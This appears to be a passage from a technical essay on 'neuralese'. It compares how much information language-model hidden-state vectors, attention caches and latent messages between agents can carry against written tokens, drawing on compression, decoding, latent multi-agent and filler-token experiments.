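The capacities so far assume that a vector can point anywhere in its space, but the vectors of trained models seem to stay within a much smaller region. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of dimensions that can describe a set of points with minimal loss of information. A curve in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though each of its points has three coordinates. Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points.

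*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to six models whose vectors are between 768 and 2,048 numbers long. Across layers, the intrinsic dimension peaked at only about 19 to 22 in every model, or 1% to 3% of the available dimensions. It did not grow with the length of the vector.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, finds something similar in 18 larger models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the part of the residual stream most closely tied to the next token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, whatever the model's width. This partly reflects the method, which builds that part from the predicted token's direction and two groups of at most twelve directions each. More varied prompts gave higher values.

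An intrinsic dimension of 20 does not by itself limit a vector to the 67 bits, or about four tokens' worth, that Shannon's formula gives for 20 dimensions at an SNR of 100. Intrinsic dimension describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, and a curve can be one-dimensional everywhere and still wind through an entire room. Superposition produces the same effect. Suppose exactly 20 features out of a million are active in each vector, with varying strengths. Small changes in those strengths move the vector in 20 dimensions, but which 20 features are active conveys about 340 more bits, and over many texts the vectors can spread across the whole space. Estimates from neighbouring points also tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, because reliable ones would need an enormous number of samples.

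A direction in which vectors vary only slightly can still carry plenty of information, because Shannon's formula depends on the ratio of signal to noise in each direction, and the noise there may be even smaller than the signal. When Guda disturbed the thousands of remaining directions, which have little variance and little direct influence on the next token, the models could no longer generate text properly. Those directions evidently carry something necessary for generating text, but this kind of experiment can't measure how many bits they carry.

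## How much can a model read back from one vector?

The capacity formulas describe an ideal code, so only an experiment can show how much a trained network can read. Kuratov and colleagues ran the most direct one. They froze a language model's weights and placed one extra vector in front of a text, where a token's embedding would normally go and where Coconut feeds in its continuous thoughts. They then adjusted only that vector until the model predicted the text. They did this separately for each text, with up to 5,000 rounds per vector.

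They tried a series of fixed lengths, with 50 passages at each, and recorded the longest length at which the model got more than 99% of the tokens right. They always gave the model the correct preceding tokens, so one mistake couldn't cause others. Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,568 tokens, or two to three pages of prose. The next length in the series was 2,048.

These passages came from old books that the models had probably seen in training. To rule out recitation from memory, Kuratov and colleagues repeated the test with fan fiction published online after the models' release. The limit for Llama-3.1-8B was again 1,568 tokens. They also tested random words from a list of 100,000, which removed any help from grammar and meaning, and the limit fell to 792 tokens.

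### From tokens to bits

The number of tokens a model can read back from a vector depends partly on how well the model predicts English text without it. To isolate the vector's contribution, Kuratov and colleagues sum −log₂ p over the text's tokens, with and without the vector. The reduction in this total, in bits, is the information gain. The last column of the table divides the gain on books by the vector's raw storage at 16 bits per number.

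| Model | Numbers in the vector | Longest book passage (tokens) | Longest random text (tokens) | Gain on books (bits) | Gain on random words (bits) | Share of storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 | 7.4% |

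Llama-3.1-8B can read back half as many tokens from one vector when the text is a list of random words instead of a novel, but the vector supplies only 7% fewer bits. This is because the vector has to supply only what the model can't predict. In a novel, the model predicts many tokens without the vector, and each additional token it gets right because of the vector takes about 4.4 bits. In a random list, earlier words barely help predict the next one, so each additional token takes about 7.3 bits and a similar number of bits covers fewer tokens.

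Results on texts too long for one vector to encode fully also suggest that its capacity is fixed. The vector still reduces the model's uncertainty about these texts by about the same number of bits. If Llama-3.1-8B had 6,000 bits of uncertainty about a passage, the best vector would leave about 1,100. The Pythia models, an older family, fit a fixed capacity less well, because the vector removed a quarter to a half more bits on random words than on books.

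The 4,866 bits are about 290 times the maximum one Llama token can carry, well short of the 3,900 times implied by the vector's raw storage size. They amount to 1.2 bits per number in the vector, which is what Shannon's formula gives when the noise is about half the size of the signal. Kuratov and colleagues report higher utilisation because they count tokens. By their definition, Llama-3.1-8B uses about 28% of its vector, but this compares predictable English tokens with a theoretical maximum in which every token carries 17 bits. Stored as a file, the vector would take up more space than the plain text.

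The length of the vector explains only part of the differences between models. OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B all take vectors of 2,048 numbers, yet their gains on books were 713, 793 and 2,120 bits respectively. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such gaps to the quality of training. The number of tokens a model can reproduce grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16, or 448 per vector.

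A better search might find larger gains than these. But the vector stayed in the model's attention cache while the model predicted all 1,568 tokens, so each forward pass extracted only about 3 bits on average. A model can therefore store thousands of bits at one position and use them as needed over many passes. The experiment doesn't show that a single reasoning step could use them all at once.

### Writing is harder than reading

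A model that reasons in vectors has to produce each one in a single forward pass. Kuratov and colleagues searched for theirs, which took up to 20 minutes per text on a fast graphics processor. Searches on the same text from different starting points often produced vectors that were no more alike than vectors for different texts. When they blended two vectors that each reproduced the same text perfectly, the blend made mistakes. A network would have trouble learning to produce such vectors if nothing about a text indicates where in the space its vector should lie.

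Encoders are networks that write the vector themselves. Kuratov and colleagues put the best lossless compression by earlier encoders at about ten tokens per vector, or at most 170 bits with a Llama vocabulary. One encoder reached 480 tokens per vector, but with a substantial loss of quality.

A model can read back more than ten tokens from one vector, however. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained an encoder and a decoder together, so that the decoder could adapt to the encoder's vectors. One pair used a masked mixer, which replaces attention with fixed learned weights. With a vector of 1,024 numbers, it reproduced 99.6% of the tokens in 256-token passages of web text and 92% in 512-token passages. A transformer pair with vectors half as long reproduced 95% and 43%, respectively.

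These encoders depended on the regularities of language. Training made no progress on sequences of random tokens, whereas Kuratov and colleagues' search did work on random words. The inputs to an encoder in a reasoning model would fall somewhere in between, since intermediate results have structure but are often new.

A vector may be useful even if it preserves only part of a text. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* tests this with web-search agents, which are language models that query a search engine and reason about the results. An encoder compresses each batch of search results into a few vectors, which the agent receives instead of the text. Training keeps the agent's weights frozen and adjusts the encoder so that the agent's next action is as close as possible to the one it would have chosen after reading the full results. For example, if the results contain a racing driver's name and pages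 of race details, and the next search is for the driver's birth year, the vectors need to preserve only the name.

Using an encoder to write vectors for a frozen model cut the number of tokens that the agents processed by 70% to 89% across two sizes of Qwen3.5 and four sets of questions. The agents' answers also improved, probably because the encoder filtered out distracting material. This is good evidence that a network can write vectors that a frozen model can use, but the likely filtering makes it weak evidence about how many bits those vectors carry.

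The same paper's capacity formula resembles the precision bound of Shi and colleagues, but it counts only the coordinates that work as independent carriers, d_eff. For m vectors with B distinguishable values per coordinate, it gives

C = m · d_eff · log₂ B.

Kuratov and colleagues' 4,866 bits could correspond to about 1,200 effective coordinates with 16 values each, or to all 4,096 coordinates with 2.3 values each. Their experiment can't distinguish between these two cases.

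### One number per vector

Reasoning involves calculating with stored content as well as retrieving it. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) studied this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and two kinds of arithmetic problem. They replaced the written digits of each intermediate result with one latent token that stores the whole number. The latent token has ten entries for each digit, with a 1 in the entry for that digit's value and 0 in the others, so 42 takes 20 entries, two of which are 1. An added output layer predicts these entries from the top-layer hidden state, and an added input layer converts them into a vector for the next step.

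On multiplication of numbers with up to five digits, the model was about as accurate with latent tokens as with a full written chain of thought. It was also tested on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. Dynamic programming, a standard method for this task, stores the best sum so far for each cell. These sums are larger than the intermediate results in multiplication, and on four-by-five grids the model was 9% less accurate with latent tokens than with a written chain of thought.

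The vector could almost certainly have held more information. A latent token in the grid task has room for a five-digit number, or 16.6 bits, no more than an ordinary token can carry. Each latent token for multiplication holds two digits, or 6.6 bits.

Zhu and colleagues suspected that the calculation between one latent token and the next was causing the difficulty. To test this, they merged neighbouring latent tokens in a five-by-five grid, so that the model had to perform up to three times as many operations per step. Accuracy hardly changed on one- and two-digit values but fell almost to zero on larger ones. They also trained simple classifiers to detect the next value in the model's layers, and these succeeded only from about layer 20 upwards, so the model needs most of its depth to compute a value before it can encode it. In this task, the amount of computation per step limited the model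 well before the vector's capacity did.

### Different vectors for different texts

Neither a search nor a specially trained encoder shows what information an ordinary forward pass stores in a vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that it gives different texts different hidden states at the last position. This seems to suggest that the vector keeps all the information in the text.

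The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. A transformer's operations are smooth enough to make this function real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different final hidden states. They then show that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot move randomly chosen starting weights into that set in any finite number of steps.

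They also looked for exceptions among 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same final hidden state in any model they tested. They counted two states as the same if they were less than one-millionth apart. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart.

But the theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so it can't show that a model has stored anything useful. It also relies on exact real numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible settings, which is fewer than the number of possible Llama texts of 3,900 tokens. At this precision, some long texts must share a vector, and Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can create such collisions.

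Even if different texts always produce different vectors, it may not be possible to recover a text from its vector. Software often checks files with a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any character does, but nobody can rebuild a file from its fingerprint. Nikolaou and colleagues have an algorithm that recovers a text exactly, and it made no mistakes on 20-token texts in the small model GPT-2, but it needs the hidden states from every position. It finds the first token by looking for the vocabulary entry that produces the first hidden state, then uses that token to find the second, and so on, so each vector only has to identify one more token. They leave efficient recovery from only the last hidden state to future work.

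### What a forward pass leaves for a reader

Badger argues that a memory is good only if someone can find a way to reconstruct the input from it with a feasible amount of computation, and sets the budget at about 24 hours on one H100 GPU. The test is to train a decoder to reproduce the whole text from one vector, a frozen language model's top-layer hidden state at the last position. Coconut and latent feedback send this same vector to the next step.

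With a Llama model of about one billion parameters, the decoder got 35% of the tokens right in 16-token texts, 11% in 64-token texts and 5.3% in 512-token texts. Small untrained networks scored 4.7% on the 512-token texts, so the decoder probably did little more than guess common tokens at that length. By comparison, Kuratov and colleagues' search had stored 512 tokens almost perfectly in a vector for a Llama model of this size.

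To test whether a weak decoder caused the poor result, Badger used an encoder known to store most of the text. A newly trained decoder recovered 77% of the tokens from that encoder's vectors, compared with 92% for the decoder trained with it. The method therefore understates what a vector contains, but not by enough to explain a score of 5%.

Badger's explanation is that next-token prediction does little to train a model to pack its input into one vector. Predicting the next token usually takes only a few of the earlier ones, and the model can look those up at their own positions. In Badger's experiments, even models that depended on such vectors stored little in them when trained only to predict the next token. These models received one vector in place of each 256-token chunk of earlier text, and they copied that text with 44% accuracy, about the same as their accuracy at ordinary prediction.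 When the training also rewarded copying, copying accuracy rose to 86%, while ordinary prediction accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. In both cases the models could see the correct preceding tokens as they copied. Without those tokens, the model trained on both tasks copied with 51% accuracy.

A feedback model may therefore need a training signal that rewards it for filling its vectors. A wide channel alone is probably not enough.

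Reproducing a text word for word is a demanding test, since the next reasoning step may need only the gist. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) measure something closer to the gist in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in English and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original. For hidden states about two-thirds of the way up the layers of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

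The descriptions are a few short paragraphs long. A 300-token description can contain at most about 5,000 bits, and probably far fewer because much of English is predictable. Most of the variation in these hidden states therefore fits into a small fraction of their raw storage. The 20% to 40% of the variation that is missing could still include details that matter to the model's computation.

The descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The hidden state may have contained only the general topic, or the describing model may have invented the detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show that at least some of the described content affects what the model does. When a model was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", they changed the description of its hidden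 state to refer to a mouse. They then rebuilt a hidden state from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the original hidden state. The model changed its rhyme accordingly in about half the attempts.

### The part that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, tries to isolate the content that a model can report and reason with. For every token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in the hidden state that makes the model more likely, on average across many texts, to produce that token now or later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, only about 25 of these directions were meaningfully active at a time, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

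If the vocabulary had 100,000 entries, the choice of 25 directions would carry at most

log₂(100,000 choose 25) ≈ 330 bits,

or about 20 times a token's maximum.

This small share of the variance had a disproportionate effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. Swapping only the part made up of word directions, about 6% to 7% of the variance, moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%.

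The model also uses the remaining content. With the word directions suppressed, it could still write fluently and draw many routine inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. The method also misses concepts that take more than one token to name. The 330 bits therefore estimate what one kind of reader can use, and a network trained on hidden states as input might read much more.

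The layer the vector comes from also matters. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the word directions showed intermediate results and abstract concepts mainly in the middle layers. When the model silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in those layers. In the last few layers, the next piece of the copied sentence replaced them. This supports Xiong and colleagues' doubt that feeding back the top-layer state alone adds much, at least in a model without special training.

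## What does the text discard that later steps cannot already read?

The bandwidth argument depends on later steps having no other way to get what a vector held. In an ordinary transformer, later positions read earlier ones through the attention cache. The common stronger claim, that the model throws away everything except the token and has to work out its understanding of the text afresh at every step, is therefore wrong for such a model.

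### How much the cache stores

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. At each layer it stores a key and a value for every token, and each of these consists of 8 heads (parts of the attention mechanism that do separate lookups) with 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits per number, this comes to

32 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits per token.

Llama's cache holds 16 times as many bits per token as the top-layer vector (65,536 bits) and about 62,000 times as many as the token itself (17 bits). Qwen3-8B's cache takes up 144 KiB per token, or 18 times the size of one vector, according to *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026). Feeding Llama's top-layer vector back would add only about 6% to the raw data that each position already leaves for later ones.

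The cache, like the vector, has less capacity than its raw size would allow. The keys and values at one layer are linear functions of the vector that enters it, and together they have 2,048 numbers, half as many as that vector. Neighbouring layers also store much of the same content, since each layer only adds an update to a running vector. A later position receives only a weighted average of the stored values from each attention head, so when a head attends to several tokens, their contents blend.

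Still, earlier text affects later tokens only through the cache. *Agent Primitives* (2026) relies on this to let one model continue from another's cache. The second model conditions its output on the stored keys and values, without processing the original text again.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether the cached vectors for a token hold more than the token's identity. They had a model process some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache before the model answered. It got 62.3% of the questions right, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when the examples stayed in the cache. The question's part of the cache therefore kept about four-fifths of the examples' benefit. The question's tokens were the same in every case, so the gain must have come from the vectors computed for them.

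### Which states stay out of reach

The cache does limit which layers can read an earlier position's output. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so a later position can read the output of layer l only at layer l + 1 and above. The top layer's output never enters the cache because there is no layer above it.

Wang and colleagues express this as a set of reachable states. For layer l at position t, it is

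R(t, l) = {(t′, l′) : t′ < t and l′ < l},

where (t′, l′) stands for the state at position t′ after layer l′, and layer 0 is the input embedding. With latent feedback, the set becomes

R(t, l) = {(t′, l′) : t′ < t and 0 ≤ l′ ≤ L},

where L is the number of layers.

When a four-layer model processes its fifth token, the four earlier positions hold 20 states, because each has an embedding and four layer outputs. Without latent feedback, layer 1 can reach 4 of these states, layer 2 can reach 8, layer 3 can reach 12 and layer 4 can reach 16. No layer can reach the four top-layer outputs. With latent feedback, layer 1 can reach all 20, but only in the sense that some path exists. The top-layer state from the fourth position arrives directly, while those from the first three arrive only to the extent that later states have preserved their contents.

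A calculation shows the effect of the restriction. Suppose a model has four layers, each layer can do one arithmetic operation, and the task is to start from 3, double it, add 1, square the result, subtract 9 and then halve. At the last token of the question, the four layers compute 6, 7, 49 and 40, which leaves no layer to do the halving.

If the model now writes "40", the embedding of "40" enters layer 1 at the next position, and that layer halves it to 20. If the model writes "so" instead, then at the next position layer 2 can read the 6, layer 3 the 7 and layer 4 the 49. Layer 4 can subtract 9 again to get 40, but no layer is left to halve it. The same happens however many times the model writes "so". With latent feedback, the 40 enters layer 1 whichever word the model writes.

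The written token solves the problem here because 40 fits into one token. Text becomes a bottleneck when the results needed at the bottom of the stack don't fit into the next token or two. A model with ten separate results near the top would have to write them out one by one, or some would be unavailable at the bottom.

How much this matters depends on which layers produce the useful results. In Llama-3.1-8B, later positions have 16 more layers in which to process the output of layer 16, but only one in which to process the output of layer 31. If most models resemble Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose intermediate results appeared mainly in the middle layers, then leaving the top-layer output out of the cache loses little content. The greater limitation is that results from the middle layers can't return to the bottom layers.

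Wang and colleagues demonstrate the restriction with short artificial texts. Some set a variable to 0 or 1, make up to 256 irrelevant changes to another variable, and end with "final state:". Others give a required count and a completed count, and the answer is whether they match. They trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the vector at the final colon, at every depth in the model. In an ordinary pass, the input to layer 1 is just the colon's embedding, which is the same in every text, so the classifier can only guess. The model needed several layers to gather the answer from the cache. When the input also included the previous token's top-layer state, the classifier could read the answer before any layer had run, with 99.6% accuracy on the counts and 100% on the variable.

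Feeding back one vector at a single step gave a smaller gain when the model had to track eight variables that the text repeatedly overwrote. Feedback at every token worked best in that case. Wang and colleagues also caution that even if a classifier can find an answer in a vector, the model may not use that answer.

### The vector adds nothing to the text

The weights and the text so far determine a hidden state, just as the question determines a chain of thought at temperature zero, so the state adds no Shannon information to them. Information theory has a general rule for this, the data processing inequality. For any function g,

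I(g(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Computing something from X cannot make it more informative about Y.

This also holds for models with latent feedback, which pass a vector along at every step. Wang and colleagues took four solutions to mathematics problems that such a model had written, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to rebuild its cache from the tokens alone. After three parallel passes over the text, the keys and values differed from the originals by about 1.2%, and the model's first choice for the next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Rebuilding the cache from the hidden states recorded during generation still gave errors of nearly 1%, so most of the discrepancy came from rounding, and the tokens and weights had determined nearly everything the vectors carried.

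Coconut is a more extreme case, because its continuous thoughts are fully determined by the question and so add zero bits to it. A sampled chain of thought adds the bits of its random draws, so by Shannon's measure text adds more information than vectors do. That is a good reason not to use this measure to decide whether vectors help a model reason.

A vector can save later steps from recomputing a result. In the arithmetic example, the question implied the 40 from the start, but working it out again takes all four layers, so a step can use the 40 only if it starts with it.

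### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. They start from a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. A rule f takes an observation x and gives each possible outcome y a probability, f[x](y). The reader's remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve:

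H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

The usable information in X about Y is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the reader sees nothing. If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An intercepted message that spells out the enemy's plans has high mutual information with them, even in code. Its usable information is close to zero for a reader who can't break the code, but decrypting the message increases it. Usable information therefore violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) stresses that such processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

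A version of the measure suited to the bandwidth argument appears in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which describes the information usable beyond what another variable already provides. Let C be everything the next step has anyway, including the cache and the sampled token. Let h be the fed-back vector, let Y be what the step has to work out, and let V be the rules that one forward pass can carry out. The vector is then worth

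I_V(h → Y | C) = H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, h).

The bandwidth argument is the claim that this quantity is large. Its Shannon counterpart is zero.

In the arithmetic example, Y is the final answer, 20. Suppose a pass that can't finish the calculation gives 100 answers equal probability, an uncertainty of 6.6 bits. If the model has written "so", the fed-back vector removes all of that uncertainty, adding 6.6 bits of information about Y. If the model has written "40", the vector adds none, because the token already provides what the step needs. Either way, the vector takes up tens of thousands of bits of storage.

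The classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained have a very small V, limited to linear rules. The question about matching counts has two equally likely answers, so the answer carries 1 bit of information. The classifiers can extract none of that information from the colon's embedding, but they can extract about 0.96 bits from the input with feedback.

The value of a vector also can't exceed H_V(Y | C), the uncertainty it could remove. When Y is the next token of a reasoning text, that is only about 1 to 2 bits on average for a capable model, and some of it comes from randomness in sampling. A vector could be worth hundreds of bits only if Y were much larger, such as the whole next page or a set of intermediate results that later steps would otherwise have to derive again.

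### When the cache is left behind

All of this assumes that the later step has the cache or the text needed to rebuild it, but often it has neither. When a long task outgrows a model's context, the model may write a summary and continue from that alone. It may also save a note for a later session, or report to another agent, such as a copy of itself working on a different part of the task. The later step then has only the tokens of the summary, note or report.

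Here the fourth premise holds in full. The reader cannot recompute the writer's hidden states, because it lacks the text that produced them. A vector can therefore carry new information even in Shannon's sense, and the comparison between 17 bits per token and thousands of bits per vector applies without the deduction for the cache. The writer can still make up the difference by writing more, which takes longer.

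Sliding-window attention has a similar effect within a single context, because a layer that uses it can look back only a fixed distance. Wang and colleagues use a window of 2,048 tokens in most layers of their own models. These layers can't directly read the states of tokens outside the window, but latent feedback gives them a summary of those states that passes from token to token.

Most of the experiments concern messages between agents. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, reviews eighteen methods for sending embeddings, hidden states or caches in place of text, and argues that a text message of limited length may leave out uncertainty and alternative hypotheses. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes a method that sends a sequence of top-layer hidden states, which a small trained network adapts for the receiver. Other methods send the cache, and *SkillMem*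 (2026) adds an external store of skills to one such system.

### Do agents do better with vectors than with text?

The best-known system is LatentMAS, introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn. Each feeds its top-layer state back in as its next input for up to 80 steps, then passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text.

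Zou and colleagues calculate that a latent step can be 236, 377 and 471 times as efficient as a token in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. These ratios match the assumption that each number in the vector independently takes one of three values, and so carries about 1.6 bits. The measured improvements are much smaller. Rossi and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points over agents that exchange text, with answers arriving about four times as fast. Zou and colleagues also prove that handing over a cache has the same effect as giving the next agent the inputs that produced it. The handover therefore saves only recomputation, and any extra content must come from the latent steps.

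Every agent in these tests also sees the question, so the solver might have done as well without the other agents' thoughts. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiving agent either the cache made for its own question or one made for a different question. They used standard benchmarks and a task that the receiver could not solve alone. In that task, the sending agent saw four invented name-codeword pairs, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given codeword.

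| Task, with Qwen3-8B | Can the receiver solve it alone? | Accuracy with the right cache | Accuracy with another question's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented codewords | No | 100% | 11% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Yes | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Yes | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| MedQA (medicine) | Yes | 75.2% | 74.8% |

The codeword results show that a cache can carry facts from one agent to another. When the receiver was given the cache from a different question, accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing because it often gave the answer that fitted that question's codewords. On the standard benchmarks, swapping in another question's cache barely changed accuracy. Yet replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy on MedQA by 14.7 points, so the receiver benefited from a well-formed cache even when it came from the wrong question. An improvement on such benchmarks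 is therefore poor evidence that one agent has passed its reasoning to another.

Cheng and colleagues also put the codewords in the receiver's prompt as plain text, and Qwen3-8B again got every answer right. Both channels can carry a few short facts, so the task can't show which one carries more.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, got more mixed results from a similar test of LatentMAS. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the latent message raised accuracy by 15 points. A message about a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so 6.7 points of the gain depended on the message being about the right problem. With Qwen3-8B, most of the gain remained when the message was about a different problem.

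A large channel can also fail to deliver anything specific to the question. Fu and colleagues trained a network to merge one model's cache into a different model's, and they report accuracy about 3% to 5% higher than with text. Cheng and colleagues tested a released version of this system on the codeword task, and the receiver answered correctly 23% of the time whether the cache came from the right question or the wrong one. Another system, KVComm, passed on 11 of the cache's 36 layers and reached 32% with the right cache, compared with 23% with the wrong one.

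Experiments in which the receiver lacks the source material are a fairer test of bandwidth, and vectors do better in them. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that a trained form of cache transfer beat both text messages and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models when the receiver had not seen the context. In a three-agent task, a receiver that combined the caches of two separately processed sets of documents outperformed one that had all the documents in its context. The caches could not contain any information about the documents that was missing from the documents themselves, so the advantage must come from how easily the receiver could use the information, or from the extra training.

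Rossi and colleagues gave three agents different Wikipedia pages, at least 40,000 tokens each, and had them report to a fourth agent, which had to answer a question. In the text version, the three agents could see the question as they wrote their reports. In the latent version, called CacheBack, they used the question to select relevant positions from what they had read, and sent those instead. Across four families of models, CacheBack was 7.3 to 20.7 points more accurate on 50 questions. With Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy from 40.7% to 55.3% and took about a third of the time.

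Much of this improvement probably comes from forwarding well-chosen passages instead of a summary, which a text-based system could do too. Most of what a CacheBack agent sends comes from positions in the source text. Rossi and colleagues point out that the agent could send those as token IDs and let the receiver process them again, which would make the messages about 75 times smaller. Only the agent's own latent steps have to be sent as vectors.

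Sending the whole cache was impossible in that experiment because it left the receiver too little context to write an answer. Several groups have tried to send less. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes sending only one layer's cache, and *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that sending only selected parts largely preserves performance. Zhang and Emu cite earlier work in which a compressed cache matched or beat the full one on several benchmarks, so a larger message isn't always more useful.

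*StateBridge* (2026) compares the channels using the same agents and prompts. Its own method sends hidden states, which are far smaller than a full cache, and adjusts them to suit the receiver. On GSM8K with OLMo3-7B, accuracy was 85.7% with text, 86.5% with the adjusted hidden states and 67.5% with LatentMAS's full cache. With Qwen3-4B, text and hidden states tied at 89.8%, and the full cache reached 88.2%.

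## Is the gain from a wider channel or from deeper computation?

Latent feedback increases the number of bits that pass from one token to the next, while looping increases the number of operations a model can perform in sequence before it writes a token. Both keep a model's unfinished work in vectors, and discussions of neuralese often treat them as one thing. If a looped model beats an ordinary one that writes the same number of tokens, the likely reason is the deeper computation, so the result is little evidence that vectors carry more information per step than tokens.

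The table compares four designs for a 32-layer model that makes 1,000 forward passes. It counts only layers that must run one after another.

| Design | What passes to the next token, besides the attention cache | Layers in sequence, in total | Longest run of layers without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | one chosen token (at most about 17 bits) | 32,000 | 32 |
| Filler tokens | nothing | 32 | 32 |
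| Looped transformer, three loops | one chosen token | 96,000 | 96 |
| Latent feedback | one chosen token and a vector | 32,000 | 32,000 |

In ordinary decoding, each pass needs the token from the previous pass, so 1,000 passes through a 32-layer model form a chain of 32,000 layers, with a readable token after every 32 layers. Latent feedback widens the channel between passes but keeps the chain the same length. Running the whole stack three times per token triples the chain's length without widening the channel.

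Filler tokens are meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. The model doesn't choose them, so it can process them all in parallel. Each layer can use results from earlier positions only if a lower layer computed them, so in a 32-layer model, no path from the question to the answer can be longer than 32 layers.

### What a row of dots can do

Filler tokens, such as repeated periods, give a model more computation without adding depth or letting it choose the symbols, so they show how much computation alone can achieve. Early results were mostly negative. Lanham and colleagues found that commercial models gained nothing when periods replaced their chain of thought. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after training on worked solutions whose parts can be computed in parallel.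 When each step of the worked solutions depended on earlier results, accuracy with filler stayed at the baseline on the longer problems.

Large recent models can use filler without special training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher then at Redwood Research, found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports gains for two open models. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36% on the equations. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well, though scrambling the numbers or letters reduced the benefit. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because computation at those positions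 can't use a question that comes later.

Brauer and colleagues then used the logit lens to look at what the model was doing during the dots. This technique applies the model's output matrix to the hidden states at every layer to show which tokens each state is closest to producing. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, one number appeared over the first few dots and the other over later ones. Their sum appeared in the top layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum was missing.

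Researchers also copied the cache entries for the dots from one set of equations into another. The first set's answer rose from about 236th to 15th among the model's candidates for the next token, so the model uses what it computes at those positions.

With dots, the intermediate results for the equations appeared in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as they did without dots, but in a written solution each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots therefore seem to spread the work of a single pass over more positions, and the gain comes from more parallel computation. Similarly, if a model does better with six continuous thoughts than when it answers immediately, some of the benefit may come from having six more positions to compute in, so six dots would be a fairer comparison.

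### Running the same layers again

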